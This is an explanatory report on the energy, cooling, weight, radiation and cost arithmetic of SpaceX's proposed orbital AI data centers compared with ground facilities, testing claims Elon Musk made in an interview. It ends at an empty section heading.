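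States have also passed laws to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. Oklahoma requires those with a peak demand of at least 75 megawatts to pay the full cost of their utility service, and Tennessee requires them to pay for any utility infrastructure they need, according to ION Analytics. Utilities can recover these costs through a tariff, a separate set of prices for very large users. It typically charges them for the lines and substations built to serve them and sets a minimum payment in case they use less power than planned. In March, large operators signed a voluntary federal pledge to build, bring or buy all the energy they use.

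Developers can afford these charges. A $1 billion bill for grid upgrades would add 2 percent to the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of AI data center capacity. But the charges do not fully protect other customers. In PJM's region, a data center that pays for its own substation still adds to the demand that raises capacity prices for everyone. Money also does little about noise or secrecy, and Gutierrez finds that offers made late in the permit process often fail. Developers that disclose their plans early and pay generously will probably win over some communities, though perhaps not enough if they need hundreds of new sites a year.

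### Would orbit escape the opposition?

A satellite uses no local water and makes no noise that neighbors can hear. SpaceX also needs far fewer permissions in orbit. Adding 200 gigawatts on the ground each year would require 800 new sites of 250 megawatts, more than all the planned data centers in Heatmap's count. Larger campuses would reduce the number, but local opposition could well become a serious limit at that pace, even if builders found enough power.

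Starmind also has opponents. Marcy, an astronomer, warns that data centers in sun-synchronous orbits would be visible for about 90 minutes after sunset and before sunrise, and that collisions could start a runaway cascade of debris. His brightness estimates are for structures 4 kilometers wide, but by the same scaling, an AI1 satellite would be about seven times as bright as a Starlink satellite and visible to the naked eye under a dark sky. Rival operators such as Blue Origin and Starcloud also have reason to object, because they want room in low orbit for their own data centers. But neither they nor the astronomers can veto the project the way a county board can veto a building.

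## Could Earth physically supply a terawatt of computing?

Earth could supply a terawatt of computing many times over. Solar farms producing a steady terawatt would cover about 1 percent of the United States, and the computers' heat would barely affect the global climate. Building that much equipment quickly is much harder. A physical limit would start to matter at perhaps 100 terawatts, more than a thousand times what all the world's data centers use now.

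Musk's answer to Patel was mostly about construction. When Patel asked whether he was talking about terawatts, Musk said yes and asked him to imagine building that many data centers and power plants.

### How big is a terawatt?

A terawatt used around the clock comes to 8,760 terawatt-hours a year, twice the electricity the United States uses. According to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), the world used 31,779 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 3.6 terawatts on average. A terawatt of computing would therefore raise world demand by more than a quarter.

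A terawatt would also be 11 to 18 times the power data centers use today. The IEA's figure for 2025 works out to an average of 55 gigawatts. The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes world energy statistics, gives a higher figure of 788 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 90 gigawatts, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*.

Sunlight is a far larger resource. Earth intercepts about 173,000 terawatts of it. Clouds and air reflect or absorb nearly half, and most of the rest falls on the oceans, but about 27,000 terawatts reach land.

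### How much land would it take?

A solar farm turns only a small part of the sunlight on its land into electricity. Its panels convert about a fifth of the light that hits them, and they cover perhaps a quarter to a third of the ground, because the rows must be spaced apart to avoid shading one another.

Mark Bolinger and Greta Bolinger found in a 2022 study of US solar farms that a typical recent farm whose panels turn to follow the Sun produced 394 megawatt-hours per acre per year. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 45 kilowatts per acre, or 11 watts per square meter.

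At 11 watts per square meter, one terawatt needs about 91,000 square kilometers (35,000 square miles). That is 1 percent of US land, as Patel estimated, or about a third of Nevada or 1 percent of the Sahara. American farmers already use more land to grow corn for ethanol.

The real area would be somewhat larger. Energy lost in the batteries and power for cooling the computers might together add a fifth. Solar farms also produce less in winter, so a builder with no other source of power might want 50 percent more panels. Even with both allowances, the total is under 2 percent of US land.

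Two weeks before the interview, at the World Economic Forum in January, Musk said that a square of solar panels 100 miles on each side could power the United States, according to pv magazine USA (2026). That is too optimistic, since at 11 watts per square meter the square would need sides of about 132 miles. But by his figure, a terawatt would need only two such 100-mile squares.

Gas or nuclear plants could also supply a terawatt. Efficient gas plants would burn about two-fifths of the gas the world now produces and emit more than 3 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. Nuclear power would take about 1,100 large reactors, more than twice the number now running. Either would be an enormous project but would need far less land than solar farms.

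### Batteries for the night

Each gigawatt of steady solar power needs about 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries, so a terawatt needs about 18,000 gigawatt-hours. The batteries must store more than 12 hours of supply because panels produce little just after sunrise and just before sunset, and because batteries should not run completely flat.

The world installed about 250 gigawatt-hours of battery storage in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*. At that rate, installing the 18,000 gigawatt-hours needed for a terawatt of computing would take 72 years. However, installations grew 46 percent that year. If that growth continued, the cumulative total would pass 18,000 gigawatt-hours in 2034. That is a long time for such fast growth to last, and much of the storage would go to other customers.

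Lithium should not be a hard limit. At about 0.1 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would contain 1.8 million tons of it, roughly 6 percent of known reserves of about 30 million tons.

At the earlier price of $250 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $4.5 trillion. The price may well fall much further, since Ember reports that battery costs dropped 20 percent in 2024 and another 45 percent in 2025. The batteries and panels together would cost about $10 trillion. But the data centers would cost $50 trillion at SemiAnalysis's price, or about a year and a half of US economic output, so anyone who could pay for them could probably pay for the solar farms too.

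### Would the computers overheat the planet?

One terawatt of waste heat spread over Earth's surface is 0.002 watts per square meter. Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square meter of sunlight, or 122,000 terawatts in total, so the waste heat would add less than a thousandth of 1 percent to that. The greenhouse gases and other pollution that people have added to the air now trap almost 3 watts per square meter, about 1,500 times as much as the waste heat would add.

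With solar power, most of this heat comes from sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Solar farms add some heat because panels are darker than most ground. For a terawatt of computing, they would add around a terawatt.

Heat matters more at the site. A 1-gigawatt data center on 760 acres gives off about 325 watts per square meter, more than the average sunlight there. Spreading the data centers out solves this, and Earth has plenty of room to do so.

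### How fast is the world adding power?

Musk's case is more convincing as a claim about speed. According to the part of its prospectus that SemiAnalysis quotes, SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, which would use about a fifth of US electricity if it ran continuously. Musk's figure for Starship was 300 gigawatts a year, which he thought could rise to 500. According to Bose, he wrote that at 300, AI in space would pass the average electricity use of the US economy every two years.

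Comparing this with power plants on the ground requires converting their rated capacity into average output. The world's solar panels produced 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Ember, which is 317 gigawatts on average. Installed capacity was about 2.8 terawatts at the end of the year, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026), and averaged about 2.5 terawatts during it. The capacity factor was therefore about 13 percent, roughly half the 25 percent Patel assumed. His figure is reasonable for a well-sited solar farm in a sunny region, but many of the world's panels are on roofs or in cloudy places.

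Estimates of the solar capacity added worldwide in 2025 range from the International Renewable Energy Agency's 511 gigawatts (IRENA, 2026) to Ember's 647 gigawatts (TaiyangNews, *Ember*). Part of the difference probably comes from whether the estimate uses the rated capacity of the panels or of the equipment that connects them to the grid. All renewables together added 692 gigawatts, or 85.6 percent of new power capacity (TaiyangNews, *IRENA*), which implies that the world added about 808 gigawatts from all sources.

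China added more than half of the new solar output. It installed 317 gigawatts of panels in 2025, by its official count (SMM, *NEA*, 2026), and its solar generation rose by 336 terawatt-hours (Zawya, 2026). Its total generating capacity reached 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October 2026, up about 409 gigawatts, or 10.9 percent, in a year, according to the latest official data (Xinhua, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*, 2026). Solar accounted for roughly 186 gigawatts of that increase and wind for roughly 118.

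| New power supply | Rated capacity added | Average output added |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, world, 2025 | 511–647 GW | 73 GW |
| All sources, world, 2025 | about 808 GW | about 100 GW |
| Solar, China, 2025 | 317 GW | 38 GW |
| All sources, China, year to October 2026 | about 409 GW | about 100 GW, if fully used |
| SpaceX's goal for orbit, per year | – | 100 GW |
| Musk's larger figure for orbit, per year | – | 300 GW |

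The first three output figures come from the actual growth in generation, but the last Chinese figure is an estimate. China's plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is a capacity factor of 33 percent, at which the new plants would average 135 gigawatts. But most of them are solar and wind, which run less than coal plants, so 100 gigawatts is more realistic. Running hours also fell by 214 from a year earlier, which shows that China was adding capacity faster than it was using it.

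The world's electricity supply grew by about 100 gigawatts of average output in 2025, the same amount that SpaceX wants to put into orbit each year. Adding that much on the ground too would roughly double worldwide growth, and adding 300 gigawatts would quadruple it. Outside China, solar output grew by only about 34 gigawatts. Musk is right that either pace would be much faster than the world has ever added power.

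The solar panel factories needed to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year largely exist, though. At good sites, that much computing would take about 400 gigawatts of panels. At Davos, Musk put China's manufacturing capacity at 1,500 gigawatts of panels a year, more than twice what the world installed in 2025, and pv magazine USA considers his figure about right. Adding 300 gigawatts of computing a year would take about 1,200 gigawatts of panels, so those factories would have to expand somewhat to supply everyone else as well. Batteries are further behind. SpaceX's goal would require 1,800 gigawatt-hours a year, seven times what was installed in 2025.

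Musk also said that China was installing more than 1,000 gigawatts of solar a year, about three times the real figure. Installations have since fallen to 110.83 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, 53.9 percent less than in the same period of 2025, according to *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). The China Renewable Energy Engineering Institute expects 200 gigawatts for the full year, as TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* reports. Installations fell mainly because developers had rushed to build before a mid-2025 policy change ended guaranteed prices for new projects, not because China ran out of land or panels. Chinese factories could probably supply much of an order for hundreds of gigawatts of extra panels a year, though a US customer would face the tariffs Musk complained about and delays in connecting to the grid.

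### When would Earth run out of room?

Musk's physical claim does become true at some scale. The table uses the same solar farms as before and spreads the computers' heat over the whole planet.

| Computing | Share of the world's land | Heat per square meter of Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TW | 0.06% | 0.002 W |
| 10 TW | 0.6% | 0.02 W |
| 100 TW | 6% | 0.2 W |
| 1,000 TW | 61% | 2 W |

Ten terawatts of computing would use nearly three times as much electricity as the world does today, but it would still fit on land that people could spare. A hundred terawatts would need an area about the size of the United States, and its heat would have roughly 7 percent of the warming effect of today's pollution, which is enough to matter. A thousand terawatts would not be feasible on the ground. Even if nuclear fusion reduced the land needed, the heat might eventually warm the planet by around 1.5°C. Somewhere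 between 100 and 1,000 terawatts, orbit becomes the only reasonable place for more computers.

Musk has far larger amounts of power in mind. He often refers to the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilizations by the energy they use. In the usual modern version, a Type I civilization uses all the energy reaching its planet, and a Type III civilization uses the output of a galaxy. Type II, the goal in SpaceX's prospectus, comes between them. In his February statement on the xAI takeover, Musk called a million satellites "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to Universe Today. At the AI1 presentation in June, he joked that visiting aliens should find us using "some respectable amount of the Sun's energy", according to The Singju Post.

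The first step is very small. The Sun puts out about 380 trillion trillion watts, so even a millionth of that is 380 million terawatts. Musk told Patel that a millionth would be roughly 100,000 times the electricity the world now generates, give or take a factor of ten. It would actually be about 100 million times, so his figure makes the goal look a thousand times closer than it is.

Musk thinks SpaceX could eventually launch about a terawatt of computing a year from Earth, and perhaps a thousand times as much from the Moon, using an electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver. At a terawatt a year, it would take 380 million years for computing to use a millionth of the Sun's output, and at the Moon's rate it would still take 380,000 years. It could happen sooner only if the launch rate kept growing. If computing started at a terawatt and grew 30 percent a year, it would pass 100 terawatts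 in about 18 years and a millionth of the Sun's output in 75. Musk's long-term argument therefore depends on exponential growth continuing well after computing has become the world's largest industry.

Forecasts for the 2030s are far below these numbers. The consulting firm Deloitte estimates that US AI data centers could need 123 gigawatts by 2035, up from 4 in 2024, according to Bose. Miller (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Initiative for Solar-Powered AI Data Centers in Orbit*, reports that worldwide projections for data centers of all kinds in 2035 range from 1,200 to 1,700 terawatt-hours a year. That is an average of 137 to 194 gigawatts, less than a fifth of a terawatt.

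Those forecasts could be far too low. If the world's AI computing doubled every year from Patel's February estimate, it would reach a terawatt in 2031. About 1 percent of US land would still be enough to power it. After another seven years of doubling, it would pass 100 terawatts, where land and heat become real problems. But at today's prices, 100 terawatts of AI data centers would cost $5,000 trillion, or about 40 years of the world's economic output. Musk accepts that chips would have to become much cheaper and that the world would need many more of them. Unless both happen on an extraordinary scale, the cost of data centers will limit AI computing on Earth long before the supply of land does.

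## How much easier are power and cooling in orbit?

Power is much easier to get in orbit, but cooling takes more equipment than it does on the ground. A solar panel in the right orbit produces four to five times as much energy a year as the same panel at a good site on Earth, and it needs very little battery storage. A satellite can shed its heat at temperatures that today's chips tolerate. The main uncertainty is weight. By SpaceX's figures, AI1 weighs about 14 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, while the most detailed independent estimate for an orbital data center is 34 to 59.

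### Staying in sunlight

Sunlight above the atmosphere provides 1,361 watts per square meter, compared with about 1,000 on the ground at midday under a clear sky. Most satellites cannot use it all the time because they regularly pass through Earth's shadow. At 550 kilometers, a satellite can spend up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in shadow, according to *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

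In a dawn-dusk orbit, Earth stays beside the satellite rather than between it and the Sun. The orbit keeps facing the Sun without fuel because the pull of Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. At 600 kilometers, a tilt of about 98 degrees to the equator gives the right rate.

Turyshev treats a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometers, the altitude SpaceX plans for AI1, as practically free of shadow. Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, choose about 1,600 kilometers as the lowest altitude that avoids shadow. The geometry supports Bargatin and colleagues, because Earth's axis is tilted and part of a 600-kilometer orbit therefore passes through Earth's shadow for about three months around one solstice. Turyshev's formula gives eclipses of up to about 20 minutes per orbit in that season. The satellite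 would be in sunlight for about 96 percent of the year, close to the 98 percent that Engadget reports.

Musk's claim that orbit needs no batteries is nearly right. AI1 would need about 55 kilowatt-hours from its batteries to run at its average power through a 20-minute eclipse. That takes more than half a ton of batteries, based on midrange values from Turyshev for battery weight and wear. SpaceX could instead slow the computers during eclipses and lose at most about 4 percent of a year's computing. A solar-powered data center on the ground needs roughly 50 times as much storage per kilowatt to get through the night.

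He also told Patel that the orbit doesn't have to be sun-synchronous, because a satellite that is high enough starts to leave Earth's shadow. That helps only far above the altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers in SpaceX's FCC filing. In Turyshev's example, a satellite at 1,200 kilometers whose orbit doesn't follow the line between day and night still has eclipses of up to 35 minutes.

### Do panels produce five times as much in orbit?

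A solar panel's rating is its output in sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter, so a one-square-meter panel that converts 20 percent of the light is rated at 200 watts. At a good site on the ground, it averages a quarter of that and produces 438 kilowatt-hours a year. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the same panel would produce 272 watts for 96 percent of the year, or about 2,290 kilowatt-hours.

| Panel on the ground | Capacity factor | Yearly output per square meter | Advantage of orbit |
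|---|---|---|---|
| World average | 13% | 228 kWh | 10 times |
| Good site | 25% | 438 kWh | 5.2 times |
| Exceptionally sunny desert, with panels that turn to follow the Sun | 30% | 526 kWh | 4.4 times |

Musk's figure of about five is right for a sunny site, which is the fair comparison because a company building a solar-powered data center would choose one. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research group Forethought, gives a range of three to five.

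Panels in orbit also lose output over time as radiation damages the cells. Turyshev assumes that they still produce 75 to 95 percent of their original power at the end of their service life. If the decline is steady, the average loss is between 3 and 12 percent. Heat lowers output too. Ordinary silicon cells convert about 20 percent of sunlight at 25°C but only 15.5 percent at 85°C, according to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026). A satellite's wings can stay much cooler than 85°C if they give off heat from both faces.

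Quartz reports that AI1's panels produce 250 watts per square meter, slightly less than the 272 in the calculation above. With that output and a midrange allowance for wear, orbit's advantage over a good site on Earth falls to a factor of about 4.4. At the same output, the original 150-kilowatt array would cover 600 square meters, and the newer array of more than 250 kilowatts would cover at least 1,000, rather than the 735 needed with Marcy's more efficient panels.

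### How large must the radiators be?

A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface emits:

P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A is the emitting area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins (Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, ε, is the surface's emission as a fraction of a perfect emitter's, about 0.9 for a good radiator coating. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

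A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square meter of panel has two square meters of emitting area. At 27°C (300 kelvins), a square meter of panel emits 827 watts, so radiating AI1's peak load of 250 kilowatts would take 302 square meters of panel. At 60°C (333 kelvins), a square meter of panel emits 1,255 watts, and 199 square meters would be enough.

Real radiators also absorb heat, so they must be larger. If each face absorbs q watts per square meter, the required emitting area becomes P / (εσT⁴ − q). The temperatures and heat loads that Gaalema and colleagues calculate imply that Earth's infrared radiation adds about 34 watts per square meter to each face at 600 kilometers. Direct sunlight can add much more. A white surface that faces the Sun and absorbs a fifth of the light takes in 272 watts per square meter.

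| Radiator temperature | No outside heat | With Earth's warmth | With Earth's warmth and one face in full sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27°C | 302 m² | 330 m² | 514 m² |
| 60°C | 199 m² | 211 m² | 273 m² |

In a dawn-dusk orbit, the Sun always shines from nearly the same side, so a satellite can keep its radiators edge-on to the sunlight. The middle column is therefore the most realistic.

### Are SpaceX's radiators large enough?

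The radiator areas SpaceX has published, 110 square meters in the early design and 158 in August, are smaller than any of these. But AI1 can run at its battery-assisted peak only for short periods, so the radiators mainly have to handle the average load.

Including heat from Earth, the early radiator would have to run at 53°C to shed its average load of 120 kilowatts, and the August one at 54°C to shed 175 kilowatts. The similar temperatures suggest that SpaceX enlarged the same design. The areas probably count one face of each panel rather than both, since otherwise the radiators would have to run above 110°C, too hot for the chips.

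Forethought considers 40 to 60°C the practical limit for the coolant, because GPUs start to slow down when the chips reach about 83°C. AI1's radiators are therefore about the right size, but with little margin. If the satellite's own wings and body blocked 15 percent of the radiators' view of space, which is within the range Turyshev considers, the August radiator would have to run at about 68°C to handle 175 kilowatts. A sustained load of 250 kilowatts would heat it to 83°C even with a clear view.

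Musk proposes designing chips that run hotter. He told Patel that raising the temperature by 20 percent in kelvins would halve the radiator's mass. This matches the formula, since 1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07. But hotter chips waste more electricity. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolate from the published operating point of Nvidia's Rubin GPU. They estimate that with liquid coolant at 60°C instead of 45°C, the chip would use 29 percent more energy per token, the unit of text that a model produces. Each watt of heat would need 17 percent less radiator, but with more heat to shed, the satellite would need about 7 percent more radiator for the same output, as well as 29 percent more solar panel. If these estimates are right, running hotter does not help with the chips SpaceX has chosen for AI1, though it might help with a chip designed for the purpose.

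SpaceX says its satellites will use a tenth as much power for cooling as data centers on the ground, because they need no chillers or fans. Pumping coolant through a radiator takes little electricity. But by Forethought's figures, the best data centers on the ground use only 7 to 10 percent of their electricity for cooling, so the saving over them is modest. The saving would be larger compared with a data center in a place like Memphis on a hot day.

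Critics often point to the International Space Station, whose radiators remove only 70 kilowatts of heat and cost $340 million to $500 million, according to *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis. The analysis puts the radiators' area at 325 square meters, while Tom's Hardware puts it at 422. With either figure, AI1 would shed at least five times as much heat per square meter. Much of the difference comes from temperature. Forethought notes that the ammonia leaves the station's radiators at about −40°C.

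The station better illustrates the problem of weight. Its radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, radiators for AI1's 175 kilowatts would weigh about 13 tons. Forethought estimates that carbon-fiber panels could shed 175 watts per kilogram, cutting the weight to 1 ton. NASA's ground tests of similar materials suggest about 90 watts per kilogram, or 2 tons. No one has yet flown such light radiators at this scale.

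### How much does a kilowatt of computing weigh?

Published estimates of an orbital data center's weight per kilowatt differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Design | Kilograms per kilowatt | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Bargatin and colleagues, tethered nodes | 5 | Each computing node |
| Gaalema and colleagues, combined panels | under 10 | Whole satellite |
| Musk, February 2026 | 10 | Planning figure |
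| SpaceX, AI1 in June 2026 | 14 | Whole satellite |
| Turyshev, May 2026 | 29 | Solar panels, batteries and radiators only |
| Turyshev, May 2026 | 34–59 | Whole satellite |
| Turyshev, August 2026 | 50–75 | Satellites plus robots and spare parts |

The August figures come from Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*.

The panels, batteries and radiators in Turyshev's design alone weigh twice as much per kilowatt as SpaceX's whole satellite. The two designs differ much less in solar panel area. Turyshev's has 5.6 square meters per kilowatt, and SpaceX's AI1 had 5.0 in June. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much each square meter weighs and how much to allow for structure, propulsion and safety margins.

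AI1's weight target, about 2.1 tons for the original 150-kilowatt design, looks difficult but possible. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the solar arrays on Starlink's next satellite will produce 50 watts per kilogram. At that rate, AI1's array alone would weigh 3 tons. The best arrays in Turyshev's range produce 165 watts per kilogram, which would cut the array's weight to 0.9 tons. A 110-square-meter radiator would add between 0.2 and 1.1 tons.

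With the lightest array and radiator, about 1 ton remains for the computers, batteries, structure, lasers and propulsion. Nvidia's first 72-GPU rack weighs about 1.4 tons on the ground, so SpaceX would have to make that hardware lighter too. SpaceX has built thousands of satellites and may have a lighter array than outsiders assume. But it has not yet flown an AI1, and its design needs to be near the best end of several ranges at once.

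### Combining panel, chip and radiator

Engineers could save weight by combining the solar cells, computer and radiator instead of building them as separate parts. Gaalema and colleagues propose square panels 1.7 meters on a side, each with solar cells on the front, chips behind them and a radiator on the back. Each panel supplies its chips with 1 kilowatt. The radiator also supports the cells, so they can be very thin.

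The idea works because good solar cells in orbit can generate about 370 watts of electricity per square meter, and the back of the same panel can radiate roughly that much heat at 20 to 30°C. Each back face is a vapor chamber, a sealed, flat container with a little water inside. The water evaporates next to the chips, condenses elsewhere on the panel and returns through a wick, which spreads the heat without a pump. The chips can therefore run at about 40°C and use less energy.

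A full satellite would have 16,000 panels in a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. It would supply 16 megawatts of computing and weigh 150 tons, light enough for a single Starship launch. But nearly every part would have to be custom-made, and the design relies on cells that produce about 500 watts per kilogram, ten times the estimate for Starlink.

Bargatin and colleagues also spread the computers out, but along a chain of nodes several kilometers long. Each node weighs 10 kilograms, supplies 2 kilowatts and has its own solar panels and radiator. The difference in gravity between the two ends keeps the chain taut and upright, so it needs no heavy frame. These designs show that physics allows a lighter satellite than AI1, but they are weak evidence of what SpaceX can build by 2028 because their weights are estimates for hardware that does not exist.

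### Radiation

Radiation slowly damages chips and randomly flips stored bits. Turyshev estimates that chips behind a few millimeters of aluminum would absorb about 5 krad (a unit of absorbed radiation) over five years in a 600-kilometer dawn-dusk orbit. Google tested its Trillium AI chip up to 15 krad without a permanent failure, though Bargatin and colleagues note that the memory began to show irregularities above 2 krad. In NASA tests, ordinary GPUs survived 6 krad but sometimes had to be restarted. Forethought expects a far lower dose, less than 1 krad over five years at 550 kilometers, so the safety margin depends heavily on the shielding.

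Permanent damage therefore looks manageable at AI1's altitude, although the memory may need extra protection. Raising the orbit to avoid the remaining eclipses would make damage a bigger problem, because Turyshev estimates that the radiation dose rises to between 12 and 20 krad at 1,200 kilometers.

Error-correcting memory fixes nearly all flipped bits. Forethought estimates that it would leave 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per GPU each year, or at most about seven on a satellite with 72 GPUs. Musk told Patel that a few flipped bits don't matter in a model with trillions of parameters. His claim is reasonable for inference, where a satellite can also reload a clean copy of the model, but in training an undetected error could spread into later steps. SpaceX plans to eventually switch to radiation-hardened chips from Terafab, according to TechSpot.

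### Failures that nobody can repair

On the ground, technicians replace broken GPUs. Nishball and colleagues estimate that 3 to 6 percent of GPUs fail each year in ways that need human intervention. Forethought uses 9 percent, based on one of Meta's clusters. At these rates, AI1 would lose two to six of its 72 GPUs a year.

If 9 percent of the chips fail each year, 38 percent will have failed after five years, so Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips. This probably overstates the added cost, because the chips fail gradually and the average loss over the five years is only about 20 percent. Nishball and colleagues allow for 20 percent spare capacity. Musk expects fewer failures, because SpaceX can run the chips on the ground first and remove those that fail early. This testing should help, but it cannot show how reliable the chips will be after a launch and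 years in orbit.

Robots could make repairs, but the parts would be heavy. Turyshev's August paper describes a 1-megawatt cluster that needs about 400 maintenance operations and 6.6 tons of deliveries a year. Most of the operations are planned replacements of old equipment rather than repairs. Over five years, the deliveries come to 33 kilograms per kilowatt, more than twice what a complete AI1 weighs per kilowatt. If AI1 is as light as SpaceX says, launching a new satellite makes more sense than servicing an old one.

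### Which problems are solved?

Getting constant sunlight and correcting errors during inference are solved problems. The physics of cooling is understood, but lightweight radiators are still unproven at this scale. A satellite can keep working after chips die, but chip failures permanently add to the cost because SpaceX has to launch panels and radiators for computers that will stop running. Weight is the largest uncertainty in the cost. A gigawatt of computing in orbit would weigh about 14,000 tons if AI1 meets its target, but 34,000 to 59,000 tons if Turyshev is right.

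## Does cheaper power pay for putting computers in orbit?

Cheaper power alone does not pay for putting computers in orbit. Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the yearly cost of an AI data center on the ground, so even free power would save no more than that. Orbit could still become cheaper if satellites also replaced the building, the substation and the cooling plant at a low enough price. Using SpaceX's figure for AI1's weight and an optimistic price for the satellite, orbit breaks even at a launch price of about $220 per kilogram. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, which is within Turyshev's range, the break-even launch price falls to about $80 per kilogram. In spring 2026, launches cost around $1,000 per kilogram according to Michigan Public (2026) and $1,500 according to Forethought.

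### What a watt costs on the ground

A large AI data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power to build, or $44 per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Computer hardware accounts for $30 of the cost per watt, and the other $14 pays for land, construction, and electrical and cooling equipment.

Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* converts such prices to a yearly cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, or $8,500 per kilowatt. It multiplies each purchase price by a "capital recovery factor", the share of the price that the owner must recover each year to replace the equipment and earn a return on the investment. The factor is 0.24 for servers, which wear out or become outdated within a few years, and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. Servers account for about 60 percent of the yearly cost.

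Epoch AI assumes that the computers draw 71 percent of their rated power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, and that grid power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours, one kilowatt of computers then uses about 7,090 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $590. That is 7 percent of the $8,500, less than the 10 to 15 percent that Patel put to Musk.

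If solar power in orbit were free and everything else cost the same, the total would fall from $8,500 to about $7,900. Musk's claim that solar power is ten times cheaper in orbit would matter little by itself, even if it were right. Halving the cost of servers would raise electricity's share of the total, but only to about 10 percent.

Chips dominate the cost of the full Starmind constellation. Its 120 gigawatts could mean 100 million GPUs, according to Ars Technica, and at $30 per watt the computer hardware would cost $3.6 trillion on Earth or in orbit. Launching the satellites at $200 per kilogram would cost about a tenth as much if they met SpaceX's weight target.

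### One kilowatt in orbit

Orbit has a better chance if the comparison includes the cost of the ground data center as well as its power. Building the data center costs $14,000 per kilowatt, or $1,820 per kilowatt a year at an annual factor of 0.13. Grid power raises the total to about $2,410, and a satellite would have to cost less than that to compete. The comparison excludes chips because both options need them. For simplicity, it also excludes staff and maintenance on the ground, and satellite control and ground stations for orbit.

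By SpaceX's figures, the AI1 satellite weighs about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, launch costs $2,800 per kilowatt. The satellite without its chips might cost another $5,000 per kilowatt, an optimistic figure that the news feature *Crunching the numbers* tried in a public cost calculator. That would bring the total to $7,800 per kilowatt.

A satellite lasts about five years, so the server factor of 0.24 suits it better than the one for buildings. The owner of a ground facility can install new chips in the same building every few years, but SpaceX has to replace the solar panels and radiators along with the chips. Failed chips add to the cost too. If a fifth of them are out of use on average, the satellite's equipment supports only 80 percent of the computing it was built for. Dividing 0.24 by 0.8 gives 0.30, so the yearly cost per working kilowatt is:

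yearly cost = 0.30 × (weight × launch price + satellite price)

With a satellite price of $5,000 per kilowatt, the results are:

| Launch price per kilogram | Yearly cost at 14 kg per kilowatt | Yearly cost at 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $7,800 | $19,500 |
| $500 | $3,600 | $7,500 |
| $200 | $2,340 | $3,900 |
| $100 | $1,920 | $2,700 |
| $50 | $1,710 | $2,100 |

At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, AI1 would cost slightly less than the $2,410 for a ground facility on grid power. A satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would need a launch price below $100 per kilogram to cost less than the ground facility.

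Many builders cannot get grid power soon, so on-site power is often the fairer comparison. Forethought prices solar panels with 12 hours of batteries and a backup gas turbine at $5,590 per kilowatt of steady supply. It prices a system that uses no fuel at $20,307 per kilowatt, mostly because that system needs 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries per kilowatt to get through several cloudy days. Multiplied by the factor of 0.13, these come to about $730 and $2,640 per kilowatt each year.

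| What the satellite replaces | Yearly cost on the ground | Break-even launch price at 14 kg per kilowatt | Break-even launch price at 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power alone | $590 | None | None |
| Building and grid power | $2,410 | $220 | $80 |
| Building, solar and gas | $2,550 | $250 | $90 |
| Building, solar and batteries only | $4,460 | $700 | $250 |

The first row has no break-even price because the satellite costs $1,500 a year, excluding launch. Solar with gas backup barely changes the result because it costs only a little more than grid power. Orbit has a large advantage only when builders can get neither a grid connection nor gas.

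The price of the satellite matters about as much as the price of launch. Each extra dollar per watt lowers AI1's break-even launch price by about $70 per kilogram. Even if launch were free, a satellite costing $8 per watt would only just match a building on grid power. SpaceX has not published what an AI1 costs to make. The $5 figure is conceivable, because Forethought estimates that a Starlink-type solar array costs about $1.20 per watt of steady supply. That leaves $3.80 for the radiator, structure, propulsion, lasers and assembly.

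### Why published estimates differ

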